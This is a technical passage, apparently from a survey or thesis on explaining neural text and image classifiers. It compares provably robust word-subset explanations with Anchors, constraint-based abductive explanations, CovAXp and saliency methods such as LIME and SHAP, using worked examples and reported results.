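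Other researchers have tried to find counterfactual explanations that remain valid when the model changes. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) searches for explanations that hold across a distribution of model parameters, such as a Bayesian neural network's posterior. This raises the question of whether such explanations also hold for a model retrained from scratch.

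*Robust to Which Model Change?* found that explanations often remain valid when a model changes, but not reliably. For one method, whose certificate is defined over a distribution of parameters, at least 94% of explanations remained valid under small parameter changes. Across all the kinds of change tested, this fell to 58.5% on a breast cancer dataset but was 95.7% on a wine dataset. Another method's certificate covered only a small interval around the original parameters, yet its explanations remained valid for 97.9% to 99.2% of the retrained and redesigned models. Neither certificate covers retraining, so only a test can show how well an explanation carries over to a retrained model.

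Such a test would take little compute for covering explanations. One could train 20 ordinary networks from different random starts, keep those that predict the same label, and call the verifier once for each to check whether the covering explanation is robust.

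## Anchors and explanations chosen for coverage

A verifier needs a network's weights and can handle only some networks. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed a method that needs neither weights nor proofs. It runs the classifier on many altered versions of a text and looks for an anchor, a rule that keeping a few particular words almost always preserves the label. For "This movie is not bad", which the paper's classifier labelled positive, those words are "not" and "bad".

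### How Anchors builds a rule

Anchors alters a text according to a perturbation distribution, D. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues describe, a word outside the rule may become a random word with the same part of speech, and words with similar embeddings are more likely replacements. If x is the original text, M the classifier and z a random altered text, a rule A has two scores:

prec(A) = Prob(M(z) = M(x)), where z comes from D and A applies to z

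cov(A) = Prob(A applies to z), where z comes from D.

A rule's precision is how often the classifier predicts the same label when the rule's words are kept and the other words may change. Its coverage is how often all of the rule's words remain when any word may change. A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. They can only estimate precision from samples, so they require Prob(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, with δ = 0.05. Among the rules that meet this requirement, the method looks for the one with the highest coverage.

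Suppose each free word in "a charming funny film" has five equally likely values, itself and four neighbours. One neighbour lowers the margin by the word's full drop (2.5 for "charming", 2.0 for "funny", 1.0 for "film" and 0.5 for "a"), and the other three leave it unchanged. The label flips if the drops add up to at least 2.9.

| Fixed words | Precision | Coverage | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.870 | 1 | no |
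| a | 0.896 | 0.2 | no |
| film | 0.928 | 0.2 | no |
| funny | 0.928 | 0.2 | no |
| charming | 0.960 | 0.2 | no |
| charming, film | 1 | 0.04 | yes |
| charming, funny | 1 | 0.04 | yes |

With "charming" fixed, the label flips only if "funny" and "film" both take their worst values, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. So "charming" alone is an anchor but not a robust explanation.

A long text has too many possible rules to test them all, so Anchors builds rules one word at a time:

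1. Start with the empty rule. In each round, add one more word to each rule from the previous round, in every possible way.
2. Run the classifier on altered texts to get a confidence interval for each new rule's precision. Take more samples for the rules that are hardest to rank.
3. Keep the ten most precise rules.
4. Accept a rule as an anchor if the lower end of its interval is above 0.95, and remember the anchor with the highest coverage.
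5. Drop any rule that covers no more than the best anchor so far, since adding words cannot increase its coverage. Stop when no rules are left.

The sampling in the second step saves many runs of the classifier, because a clearly bad rule can be rejected after a few samples. A rule near the threshold needs many more. For example, confirming that a precision of 0.96 is above 0.95 would take thousands. Ribeiro and colleagues report that their explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes to compute.

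They also tested whether anchors help people predict a model's output on new cases. The 26 students in the test could make a prediction or answer "I don't know". After seeing one explanation of an income classifier, students with an anchor were right in 100% of the predictions they made, compared with 68% for students with a LIME explanation, which gives each feature a weight. But they made a prediction in only 43% of cases, against 89% with LIME. Anchors help people recognize when they have no basis for a prediction, which may be their main practical advantage. The difference in accuracy wasn't consistent, however. After two explanations of the same classifier, students were right in 87% of their predictions with anchors and 90% with LIME.

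Anchors can be very long when a prediction is close to the boundary between two labels. In one case, the income classifier gave its answer a probability of only 0.57, and the anchor needed nine of the person's twelve features. Robust explanations have the same problem when almost any change can flip the label.

### What the released code does with text

The released code differs from the published description. According to Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, the code by default replaces each free word with the token "UNK", for "unknown", with probability 1/2, and looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage. If a rule fixes particular positions, these goals are equivalent under this sampling, because a rule that fixes m positions has coverage 1/2^m.

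Lopardo and colleagues studied classifiers that count words and give more weight to words that are rare in the training texts. For these classifiers, replacing a word with "UNK" is the same as deleting it. One simple classifier labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor is "very" and "good", as it should be. But if "very" occurs five times in a review, the anchor usually doesn't include it.

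With "good" fixed, the label changes only if the sampler replaces every "very". With four occurrences, the probability of this is 1/16, so the precision of "good" alone is 0.9375, just below the 0.95 threshold. With five, the probability is 1/32 and the precision is about 0.969, so "good" is enough. The label still depends on "very" as much as before. A robust explanation over the same replacements would have to fix at least one "very", however often the word occurs, because its guarantee must hold even when every unfixed "very" is replaced.

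More reassuringly, Lopardo and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers and under some conditions, an idealised version of Anchors picks the words that contribute most to the label. They also compared the released code's anchors with the same number of top-ranked words, measuring overlap as the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For a logistic model, the average overlap was 0.69 on restaurant reviews but only 0.32 on IMDB. On reviews where the model gave its label a probability below 0.75, the averages were 0.82 and 0.59.

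The overlap is lower for confident predictions because many short rules pass the threshold, and the code picks among them more or less at random. Lopardo and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers when they ranked words by the network's gradient and each word's rarity. An anchor for a confident prediction may therefore be one of many equally good choices, like a single ORE from a large collection.

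Coverage can also be misleading if its definition changes. Lopardo and colleagues define it as the share of documents in a collection that contain the anchor's words. One of their restaurant reviews has the anchor "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. The precision was measured on altered copies of that one review, so it does not show how often the classifier gives a positive label to the 12% of reviews that contain these words.

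### From high precision to a guarantee

La Malfa and colleagues prove two results that connect anchors with robust explanations. The first is that a robust explanation has a precision of exactly 1 if D only produces texts inside the perturbation set. Every text that D can produce with the explanation's words fixed then lies in the region where the verifier has proved the label, so the label never changes.

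A precision of 1 doesn't guarantee the prediction everywhere in the box. If D uses only real words, the rule can still fail at a point that no word occupies. An estimated precision of 1 guarantees even less, because the sampler may have missed a rare failure.

The second result is that if E′ contains all the words of E and some others, then cov(E) ≥ cov(E′). Every text that keeps the words of E′ also keeps those of E, so adding words never increases coverage. La Malfa and colleagues therefore consider minimising length a sensible way to get high coverage.

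A shorter rule is guaranteed to cover at least as much as a longer one only if the longer rule contains it. Suppose a distribution keeps "charming" in 10% of texts, and "a" and "film" in 90% each, independently. The rule "charming" covers 10% of texts, while the longer rule "a" and "film" covers 81%. Coverage is also useless if D draws from all the vectors in a box, because the chance of drawing a word's exact original vector is zero, and so every non-empty rule has zero coverage.

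### How many anchors are robust

La Malfa and colleagues computed anchors for their SST and Twitter classifiers, using a distribution in which a language model suggests replacements that fit the context. They then used a verifier to check whether each anchor was also a robust explanation. For this check they used k-nearest-neighbour boxes, which enclose the embeddings of a word's k closest words, with k = 15 for the fully connected networks and k = 25 for the convolutional ones.

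| Network | Collection | Average precision | Robust anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | SST | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected | Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional | SST | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional | Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

Almost none of the anchors guaranteed the label, although their average precision was far above the threshold. The samples were small. With 40 texts per collection, the first three percentages would correspond to 5, 3 and 0 anchors, while 5.4% is consistent with 2 out of 37.

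La Malfa and colleagues describe the anchors for convolutional networks as even more brittle, but they tested those anchors with larger boxes. Some that failed might have passed with k = 15, so the figures can't show whether the type of network made any difference.

An anchor can have high precision without being robust, because precision is an average and robustness concerns the worst case. Suppose an anchor leaves eight words free and each has 15 equally likely replacements, which gives about 2.6 billion possible texts. If the anchor's precision is 0.996, the classifier assigns a different label to about 10 million of them, and a single one is enough to make the anchor non-robust.

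The two tests also cover different changes. La Malfa and colleagues expected precise anchors to be fairly robust, because the boxes are small compared with the range of texts that the language model can produce. But a verifier can also change the free words to vectors that no sampled text can produce. If padding tokens are free too, it can change them as well, while a sampler that replaces words would probably not.

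Ribeiro and colleagues offer a high probability over sampled texts, not a worst-case guarantee, as La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge, so these failures don't show that Anchors doesn't work. Someone who only wants to know what usually happens when ordinary words change may not care about a failure at an artificial point. The percentages also don't separate failures that involve real words from those that don't. One could check this by searching for counterexamples among the k neighbours themselves, which requires only running the network. Any counterexample found this way would be a text with real words and a different label, which would be a much stronger objection to the anchor.

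### Repairing an anchor

An anchor that isn't robust can still be a useful starting point. La Malfa and colleagues keep all its words and add the set of words that makes it robust while minimizing the ORE objective. This is the ORE problem with the extra condition F′ ⊆ E, where F′ is the set of words in the anchor. They call this condition an include constraint, and both exact algorithms can handle it.

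For "a charming funny film", the anchor is "charming". The verifier finds a counterexample that changes "funny" and "film", so the repaired set must include at least one of them. Adding either word makes the set robust. This raises the precision from 0.96 to 1 but reduces the coverage from 0.2 to 0.04.

In this case the repaired anchor is also an ORE, but repair doesn't always produce one. The pair "a" and "funny" also has a precision of 0.96, because the label flips only if "charming" and "film" both take their worst values. The smallest repair that keeps this pair has three words, one more than an ORE. If the added word is "charming", "a" is no longer necessary, but the include constraint keeps it. Repair therefore makes most sense when a user has a reason to keep the anchor's words. Otherwise, it is better to look for an ORE directly.

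La Malfa and colleagues repaired anchors for three SST reviews, including the one about the dreadful film, this time for a convolutional network that classified it correctly. For larger networks, one could instead use the deletion method and try to free only the words outside the anchor. Repairing a three-word anchor in a 100-word review would then take at most 97 calls to the verifier. No added word would be superfluous, though a different set of added words might be smaller.

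### Choosing explanations by the inputs they cover

Abductive explanations guarantee the label by definition, so choosing among them by coverage doesn't reduce precision. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) uses coverage to remove redundant explanations when some combinations of features are impossible. It defines an explanation's coverage as the set of possible inputs that match it. Because this coverage is a set rather than a probability, it doesn't require a distribution over inputs.

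A version of one of their examples has three yes-or-no features. Suppose the first two record whether each of two smoke sensors has detected smoke, and the third records whether an alarm light is on. The light is on exactly when at least one sensor has detected smoke, so only four of the eight combinations are possible: (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The classifier outputs "fire" when the light is on. For the input (1, 1, 1), any one of the features is enough to guarantee the output:

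| Explanation | Possible inputs it covers |
|---|---|
| first sensor = 1 | (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1) |
| second sensor = 1 | (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) |
| light = 1 | (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) |

All three explanations are subset-minimal and contain one feature, so neither minimality nor length can distinguish them. But the third, "light = 1", covers every input that the others cover and more. Cooper and Amgoud keep an explanation only if no other sufficient explanation covers all the same inputs and at least one more, so here they keep only "light = 1".

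In the general version of the example, the last of n features is 1 exactly when at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the other features are 1. With 21 features all equal to 1, a single one-feature explanation covers 184,756 redundant explanations of ten features each.

Coverage can't decide between two explanations that cover the same inputs. For example, if one feature equals 1 exactly when two others both do, setting that feature to 1 covers the same inputs as setting the other two to 1. Cooper and Amgoud's strictest definition keeps only one of these explanations, but it can be either, so a user who prefers short explanations needs another rule to select the shorter one.

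The explanation with the widest coverage also need not contain the features the classifier uses. Suppose a different classifier reads only the two smoke sensors and outputs "fire" if either is 1. It gives the same output as the first classifier on all four possible inputs, so the only remaining explanation is still "light = 1", although this classifier never reads the light. That is a correct and general rule for predicting the output, but it would mislead an engineer who wanted to know which sensor to repair.

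Without constraints, Cooper and Amgoud's minimal explanations are the same as ordinary abductive explanations. For text, La Malfa and colleagues let each free word vary independently, so every combination is possible and comparing coverage in this way would not remove any subset-minimal explanation. It could help if the perturbation sets excluded unrealistic combinations. For example, if "Los" in a certain position were always followed by "Angeles", but "Angeles" could also follow other words, an explanation with "Angeles" would cover more texts than the same explanation with "Los" instead.

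Selecting for coverage makes the problem harder. Checking that no other sufficient explanation has greater coverage is Π₂ᵖ-complete. The class Π₂ᵖ consists of the complements of the problems in Σ₂ᵖ, described earlier.

### Guarantees that hold only for a sample

Cooper and Amgoud also consider a version that checks an explanation only against a sample of inputs with known labels, which takes much less computation. With m inputs and n features, finding a subset-minimal explanation takes time at most proportional to mn². The method works for any classifier because it uses only the classifier's outputs.

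The result can be wrong outside the sample. In one of their examples, a classifier outputs 1 if the first two of four features are both 1 or the last two are both 1. In all six sampled inputs, the second feature is 1 whenever the first is, so the first feature alone appears sufficient. But the classifier labels (1, 0, 0, 0) as 0.

Explanations derived from a sample can also contradict one another. Suppose a classifier labels a mouse a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle a non-mammal because it lays eggs. Both explanations may fit a sample that contains no platypus, but they imply opposite labels for a platypus, which does both. Guarantees over all possible inputs rule out such conflicts.

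A 2026 method called CovAXp looks for short explanations of this kind. Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, in *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations*, illustrate it with five yes-or-no features, A to E, and a sample of nine inputs. The target input has the value 1 for every feature and the label 1. Six inputs in the sample have the label 0, and they differ from the target as follows:

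| Input with label 0 | Features that differ from the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | D, E |
| 2 | A |
| 3 | C |
| 4 | A, E |
| 5 | B, D |
| 6 | B, D, E |

An explanation must include at least one feature from each row, or it would also match an input with the wrong label. Meeting this condition is enough to make it consistent with the whole sample. OREs have the same hitting-set condition, except that their counterexamples come from a verifier instead of a fixed list.

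CovAXp first tries the features with the highest "feature coverage", which is the number of rows that contain the feature plus the share of the sample's label-1 inputs that have the same value as the target. E scores highest with 3 + 1 = 4, followed by D with about 3.67. CovAXp starts with E and adds D, but it can't complete the explanation without making one of them superfluous, so it removes D and arrives at {A, B, C, E}. No feature in this set is superfluous, but {A, C, D} also hits every row with only three features. CovAXp misses this smaller set because it started with E, which the set doesn't contain.

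The sample also omits one input that matches {A, B, C, E}, namely (1, 1, 1, 0, 1), so that input's label could be 0. To establish an ORE, a verifier would have to rule this out.

Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues compared CovAXp with Anchors and other methods on 35 collections of tabular data, using random forests as the classifiers. None of the collections contained text as such. These are averages over the 322 cases in their comparison:

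| | Anchors | CovAXp | Shortest consistent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the rule | 4.16 | 2.48 | 2.36 |
| Time (seconds) | 62.0 | 0.11 | 1.36 |
| Inputs with other labels that the rule excludes | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Inputs with the same label that the rule covers | 26% | 13% | 10% |

CovAXp was much faster than Anchors, and its rules were nearly as short as possible. The 100% in the third row is less impressive, because CovAXp built its rules from the same sample that Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues used for the evaluation. Anchors generated its own samples, so it was tested on inputs it hadn't used. A fairer test would use new inputs for both. In the last row, Anchors' rules covered twice as many inputs with the same label, which is surprising because CovAXp is named after coverage. Anchors could cover more partly because it didn't have to exclude every input with a different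 label.

Using CovAXp on text would require a suitable sample. Real reviews rarely share most of their words in the same positions, so fixing nearly any word would exclude all the other reviews, and a rule with one irrelevant word could be perfectly consistent. Altered copies of the review being explained would work better, but the guarantee would then cover only those copies.

### Covering inputs and covering networks

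These methods all measure coverage over inputs to one classifier, whereas a covering explanation concerns one text and many networks sampled from a Bayesian neural network.

| Method | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Anchors | share of altered texts to which a rule applies |
| Cooper and Amgoud | set of possible inputs that match an explanation |
| CovAXp | for each feature, mainly the sampled inputs with other labels that it excludes |
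| Covering explanation | sampled networks that have the subset as an ORE |

The two kinds of coverage can give opposite results. If every sampled network needs all ten words of a review to guarantee the label, the whole review has a covering probability of 1, but a rule requiring all ten words applies only to that exact text. Adding a word can never increase the share of texts to which a rule applies, but it can raise the covering probability from 0 to 1. This would happen if "charming" alone never guaranteed the label, while "charming" and "funny" together were an ORE in every sampled network.

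## Comparison with saliency scores

Saliency methods such as LIME and SHAP score every word instead of selecting a few. Taking the highest-scoring words gives a short explanation quickly and without a verifier, but those words may not guarantee the label.

### What each method computes

LIME makes many altered copies of a text, for example by removing random words, and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple formula g, usually a linear one, to the results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) writes this as choosing the g that minimises

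Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over the altered copies z, f(z) is the classifier's output for z, π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated formulas. The coefficients of g are the scores.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the words and the payout is the classifier's output. Suppose we remove all the words and put them back one at a time. A word's Shapley value is the change in output when that word returns, averaged over every possible order. KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, is LIME with a particular π and no penalty.

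Integrated gradients needs access to the network's gradients and a baseline input b, such as a text of neutral words. It moves in a straight line from b to the real input x and adds up the gradient along the way. The score for input number i is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), and a word's score is the sum over its coordinates.

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) describes layer-wise relevance propagation as starting from the output and passing relevance back to the input layer. In its simplest form, each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit with a relevance of 8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, it passes 6 back to the first and 2 to the second.

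### High scores without a guarantee

Consider a classifier that labels "charming, not dreadful" as positive. Let c, n and d equal 1 when "charming", "not" and "dreadful" are in place, and 0 when a neutral word replaces them. The margin is

m = 2c − 3n − 5d + 9nd,

and the label is positive when m is above zero. As in the earlier example, "not" and "dreadful" are each negative alone but positive together. The full text has a margin of 3.

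Adding "not" lowers the margin by 3 if "dreadful" is absent and raises it by 6 if "dreadful" is present. "Dreadful" is added before "not" in half of the orders, so the Shapley value of "not" is (−3 + 6)/2 = 1.5. The same calculation gives (−5 + 4)/2 = −0.5 for "dreadful", and "charming" always adds 2. Integrated gradients with the neutral text as its baseline gives the same three scores, as does LIME if it weights all eight combinations equally and has no penalty.

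The two highest-scoring words are "charming" and "not", but fixing them isn't enough:

| Fixed words | Sum of their scores | Lowest possible margin | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| charming, not | 3.5 | −1 | no |
| charming, dreadful | 1.5 | −3 | no |
| not, dreadful | 1.0 | 1 | yes |

No single word is enough either, so the only subset-minimal explanation is {"not", "dreadful"}. It leaves out the highest-scoring word and includes the lowest-scoring one. Ranking the words by absolute score would lead to the same mistake.

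LIME's linear formula has a constant term of −2.25, so with "dreadful" removed it predicts a margin of 2 + 1.5 − 2.25 = 1.25. The real margin is −1. The formula overestimates it because "not" raises the margin only when "dreadful" is present.

The scores in this example are already exact, so a more accurate scoring method would not help. *Verified SHAP* (2026), for example, removes sampling error by using ideas from neural network verification to put proven bounds on exact Shapley values.

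### Degree, sign and cost

Saliency scores can show that one word matters much more than another, whereas a subset only separates fixed words from free ones. A robust explanation also does not show how strongly the classifier favours the label. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) notes that abductive explanations guarantee the class but not the model's confidence, and proposes extending the guarantee to both. For "a charming funny film", fixing "charming" and "film" lets the margin fall to 0.4, whereas fixing "charming" and "funny" keeps it at 1.4 or more. If the guarantee required a margin of at least 1, only the second pair would qualify.

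A score also has a sign, so it can show that a word counted against the label, which a subset cannot. This is useful for mixed reviews, but the sign comes from an average over many altered texts and may be wrong for the text itself. For example, "dreadful" scores −0.5 above, yet removing it from the actual review lowers the margin from 3 to −1.

The largest practical advantage of saliency scores is speed. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, report that LIME and SHAP took less than a second per image for classifiers built from decision trees. On a dataset of German credit applications, Refaeli and colleagues needed almost an hour per prediction to find a proved explanation with the deletion method, and over two minutes with their own faster algorithm. LIME and SHAP also need only the classifier's outputs, so they work for models far beyond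 what any verifier can handle.

### Fixing the top-scoring features

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, tested directly how well high-scoring features protect a prediction. They fix the top K features and look for the smallest change to the others that flips the label. If E is the set of fixed features, this distance is

D(E) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and δ is zero on E.

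A larger distance D(E) means that, with the features in E fixed, the free features must change more before the label changes. If the perturbation set limits the total change to the free features, E is a robust explanation exactly when that limit is below D(E).

In the example above, suppose c, n and d can take any value. Lowering d by 0.75 brings the margin to zero when "charming" and "not" are fixed, while c has to fall by 1.5 to do the same when "not" and "dreadful" are fixed.

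Hsieh and colleagues repeated the measurement for different values of K and summarised each method by the area under the resulting curve, averaged over 100 examples. The classifiers were a convolutional network for handwritten digits, a larger network for photographs, and a recurrent network that sorts text from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics with 71% accuracy. They also reversed the test by changing only the top features, in which case a smaller distance is better. The last column of the table gives the reversed test for text:

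| Ranking | Digits | Photographs | Text | Text, changing only top words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.44 | 17.98 | 1.71 | 7.64 |
| SHAP | 75.48 | 18.25 | 1.81 | 3.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 85.98 | 26.01 | 1.86 | 3.14 |
| Plain gradient | 88.00 | 27.13 | 1.97 | 2.91 |
| Hsieh and colleagues' method | 98.01 | 31.62 | 2.13 | 2.41 |

For text, fixing SHAP's top words protected the label only about 6% better than fixing random words, compared with 15% for the plain gradient. The same scores were much better at finding words that can flip the label, with less than half the distance of a random ranking. This makes sense because one influential word is enough to flip a label, but protecting the label requires fixing enough of the influential words, so it can still flip if the ranking misses a few.

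Hsieh and colleagues' own method adds features one at a time, each time picking the one that increases the distance most on average when combined with other random features. This lets it detect pairs such as "not" and "dreadful". It had the best results in every column, but Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they designed it to optimise this measure.

They suspect that the plain gradient did better than SHAP and integrated gradients because it needs no baseline. The choice of baseline can bias the scores. For example, if removing a pixel means making it black, the pixels of a black dog may score close to zero.

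The distances come from a gradient-guided attack rather than a verifier, so they are upper bounds and don't prove that any of the sets is robust.

### Comparisons with proved subsets

More recent comparisons use proofs, but not for explanations made of words. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, by Bassan and colleagues, studies additive networks, which score each feature separately. People usually interpret these networks by plotting each feature's contribution at sampled points. In an example with credit data, someone reading the plots could conclude that one feature alone guarantees a positive result, although small changes to either of two others can flip it. Sampling can also miss a narrow dip in one feature's curve that is deep enough to change the label. These examples are illustrations and don't show how often such mistakes occur.

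Refaeli and colleagues provide numbers, for networks whose components each process one or two features. They ran the deletion method in order of sensitivity, a simple kind of saliency score, and compared the results with the smallest explanations, which their own algorithm can find when few components overlap:

| Dataset | Smallest explanation (% of features) | Deletion by sensitivity | Deletion in a fixed order |
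|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 19.5 | 23.7 | 25.7 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 19.7 | 23.7 | 31.5 |
| German Credit | 31.3 | 54.8 | 66.3 |
| HELOC (home loans) | 21.1 | 62.3 | 55.2 |

Sensitivity was a fairly good guide for the first two datasets and a poor one for HELOC, where it did worse than an order that ignores the scores. It also did worse on two of the five datasets not shown. The HELOC runs took 54 minutes on average, so some may have reached a time limit and kept unnecessary features.

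LIME seems to be a worse guide than sensitivity for finding a minimal group of pixels that can flip the label, meaning one from which no pixel can be dropped. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* tried both for ordering the pixels in this search. The verified group left out many pixels that LIME ranked highly and included some with low scores.

### Covering explanations built from scores

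Falconmore also built covering explanations from saliency scores computed with layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and SHAP. The experiments used 100 networks sampled from each of two Bayesian neural networks, a fully connected one for MNIST's handwritten digits and a convolutional one for GTSRB's traffic signs.

A saliency method produces a full map of scores for each sampled network, and each map must first be converted into a set of pixels. Falconmore's simpler version keeps every pixel that scores above a threshold, which was 60% of the highest score for the digits and 15% for the traffic signs. The covering explanation is then the set obtained from the largest number of networks.

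The covering probabilities were very low for all three methods. This is almost inevitable, because two networks count as agreeing only if their sets match pixel for pixel. Suppose 20 pixels have scores near the threshold and each independently passes it in half of the networks. Any particular combination of those pixels then has a probability of 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, even if the networks' sets match on every other pixel.

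Falconmore's other version sets scores below the first threshold to zero and then accepts any set of pixels whose total score passes a second threshold. Each network has many acceptable sets, so it is easier to find one that many networks share. The covering probabilities were much higher, and on average highest for layer-wise relevance propagation.

That result is weak evidence that layer-wise relevance propagation is more stable. The published examples are three digits and one traffic sign, and the probabilities depend on the second threshold. Lowering it makes more sets acceptable, which can raise the highest probability but never lower it. Taken literally, the definition also favours the whole image. Once the low scores are set to zero, adding a pixel never lowers the total, so the whole image passes whenever any set does. Falconmore's algorithm limits this by recording a set only if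 removing at least one of its pixels would bring the total below the threshold.

A high covering probability also doesn't mean that the pixels guarantee the label. In the "charming, not dreadful" example, {"charming", "not"} has a total score of 3.5. If every sampled network behaved like that classifier and the second threshold were 3, this set would have a covering probability of 1 without guaranteeing the label in any of the networks. An ORE with the same probability would guarantee the label in all of them.

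The percentile method of Bykov and colleagues, also called union and intersection, avoids exact matching because it treats each feature separately. Suppose half the networks give "not" a score of 3 and "dreadful" a score of 0, while the other half do the reverse. For both words, the 25th percentile is 0 and the 75th is 3, even though no network scored both highly. A covering explanation would instead return one of the two words with a probability of 0.5, which at least corresponds to what half the networks do.

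However, percentiles keep the sizes of the scores, which Falconmore's sets discard. Falconmore also objects that the method has no statistical guarantees, but this is easy to fix with a standard bound for percentiles, which has the same formula as the bound for covering probabilities. For example, a feature's median score across 100 sampled networks lies between the true 36th and 64th percentiles with 95% confidence.

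### Scores from explanations

One can also calculate scores from proved explanations. Yu and colleagues define the formal feature attribution of a feature as the share of all abductive explanations that contain it. For example, "A charming funny film" has three subset-minimal explanations: {"charming", "film"}, {"charming", "funny"} and {"a", "funny", "film"}. "Charming", "funny" and "film" each appear in two of the three, so they score 2/3, while "a" appears in one and scores 1/3.

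These scores don't reflect that changing "charming" can lower the margin by 2.5, while changing "film" can lower it by only 1.0. Yu and colleagues also define a weighted version, in which each explanation divides one point equally among its features and a feature's score is its average number of points per explanation. Appearing in a short explanation therefore adds more to a feature's score. Instead of explanations, a third version counts the smallest groups of words that can flip the label when changed. In this example there are four such groups, all pairs. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* uses this version for images.

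| Word | Share of explanations | Weighted share | Share of groups that can flip the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| charming | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| funny | 2/3 | 5/18 | 1/2 |
| film | 2/3 | 5/18 | 1/2 |
| a | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

Both alternatives rank "charming" first. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) identifies the plain and weighted shares with the Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices, which measure voters' power in a committee. SHAP and formal feature attribution therefore both use game theory but divide credit by different rules.

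Formal feature attribution resembles the probability q behind Falconmore's feature uncertainty, but it is a proportion of one network's explanations rather than a proportion of networks. In the "satisfying summer blockbuster" review, any one of nine positions was enough to guarantee the prediction, so each has a formal attribution of 1/9, although its q could be 1.

Yu and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP with exact formal attributions on 11 tabular datasets, using classifiers built from decision trees. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the feature rankings agreed. Tau is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The averages ranged from −0.36 to 0.22 for LIME and from −0.39 to 0.27 for SHAP, so there was little agreement. In one example about income, both methods gave weight to a person's family relationship, which was in none of the formal explanations.

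Yu and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP are often wrong about which features matter, but that follows only if formal attribution is the right standard. In "charming, not dreadful", the formal attribution is 1 for "not" and "dreadful" and 0 for "charming", because no subset-minimal explanation contains "charming". But "charming" adds 2 to the margin, which SHAP correctly reflects. The scores differ because SHAP measures a feature's effect on the output, while formal attribution measures its role in guaranteeing the label.

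Formal attributions can also conflict with the shortest explanation. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, explain why a finite automaton rejects a path of 13 steps through a maze. The last step alone guarantees rejection, because no path of that length ending with a move to the right can succeed. But the last step appears in only one of the eight explanations and scores 0.125, while step 11 appears in five and scores 0.625, although it does not guarantee rejection by itself. Step 11 still scores higher in the weighted version, at 0.3125 to 0.125. A word that is an ORE on its own can therefore rank near the bottom because there are many other explanations.

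Exact scores require finding every explanation, and the number of explanations can grow exponentially. Yu and colleagues therefore stop the search early and use the explanations found so far. For images of 10 × 10 pixels, their scores after ten seconds were already closer to the exact scores than those of LIME or SHAP, and after 20 minutes Kendall's tau had reached 0.80 to 0.92. Neural networks take longer. In *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, finding just 100 groups of pixels that can flip the label took an average of about four minutes for a traffic-sign classifier and about two hours for a digit classifier.
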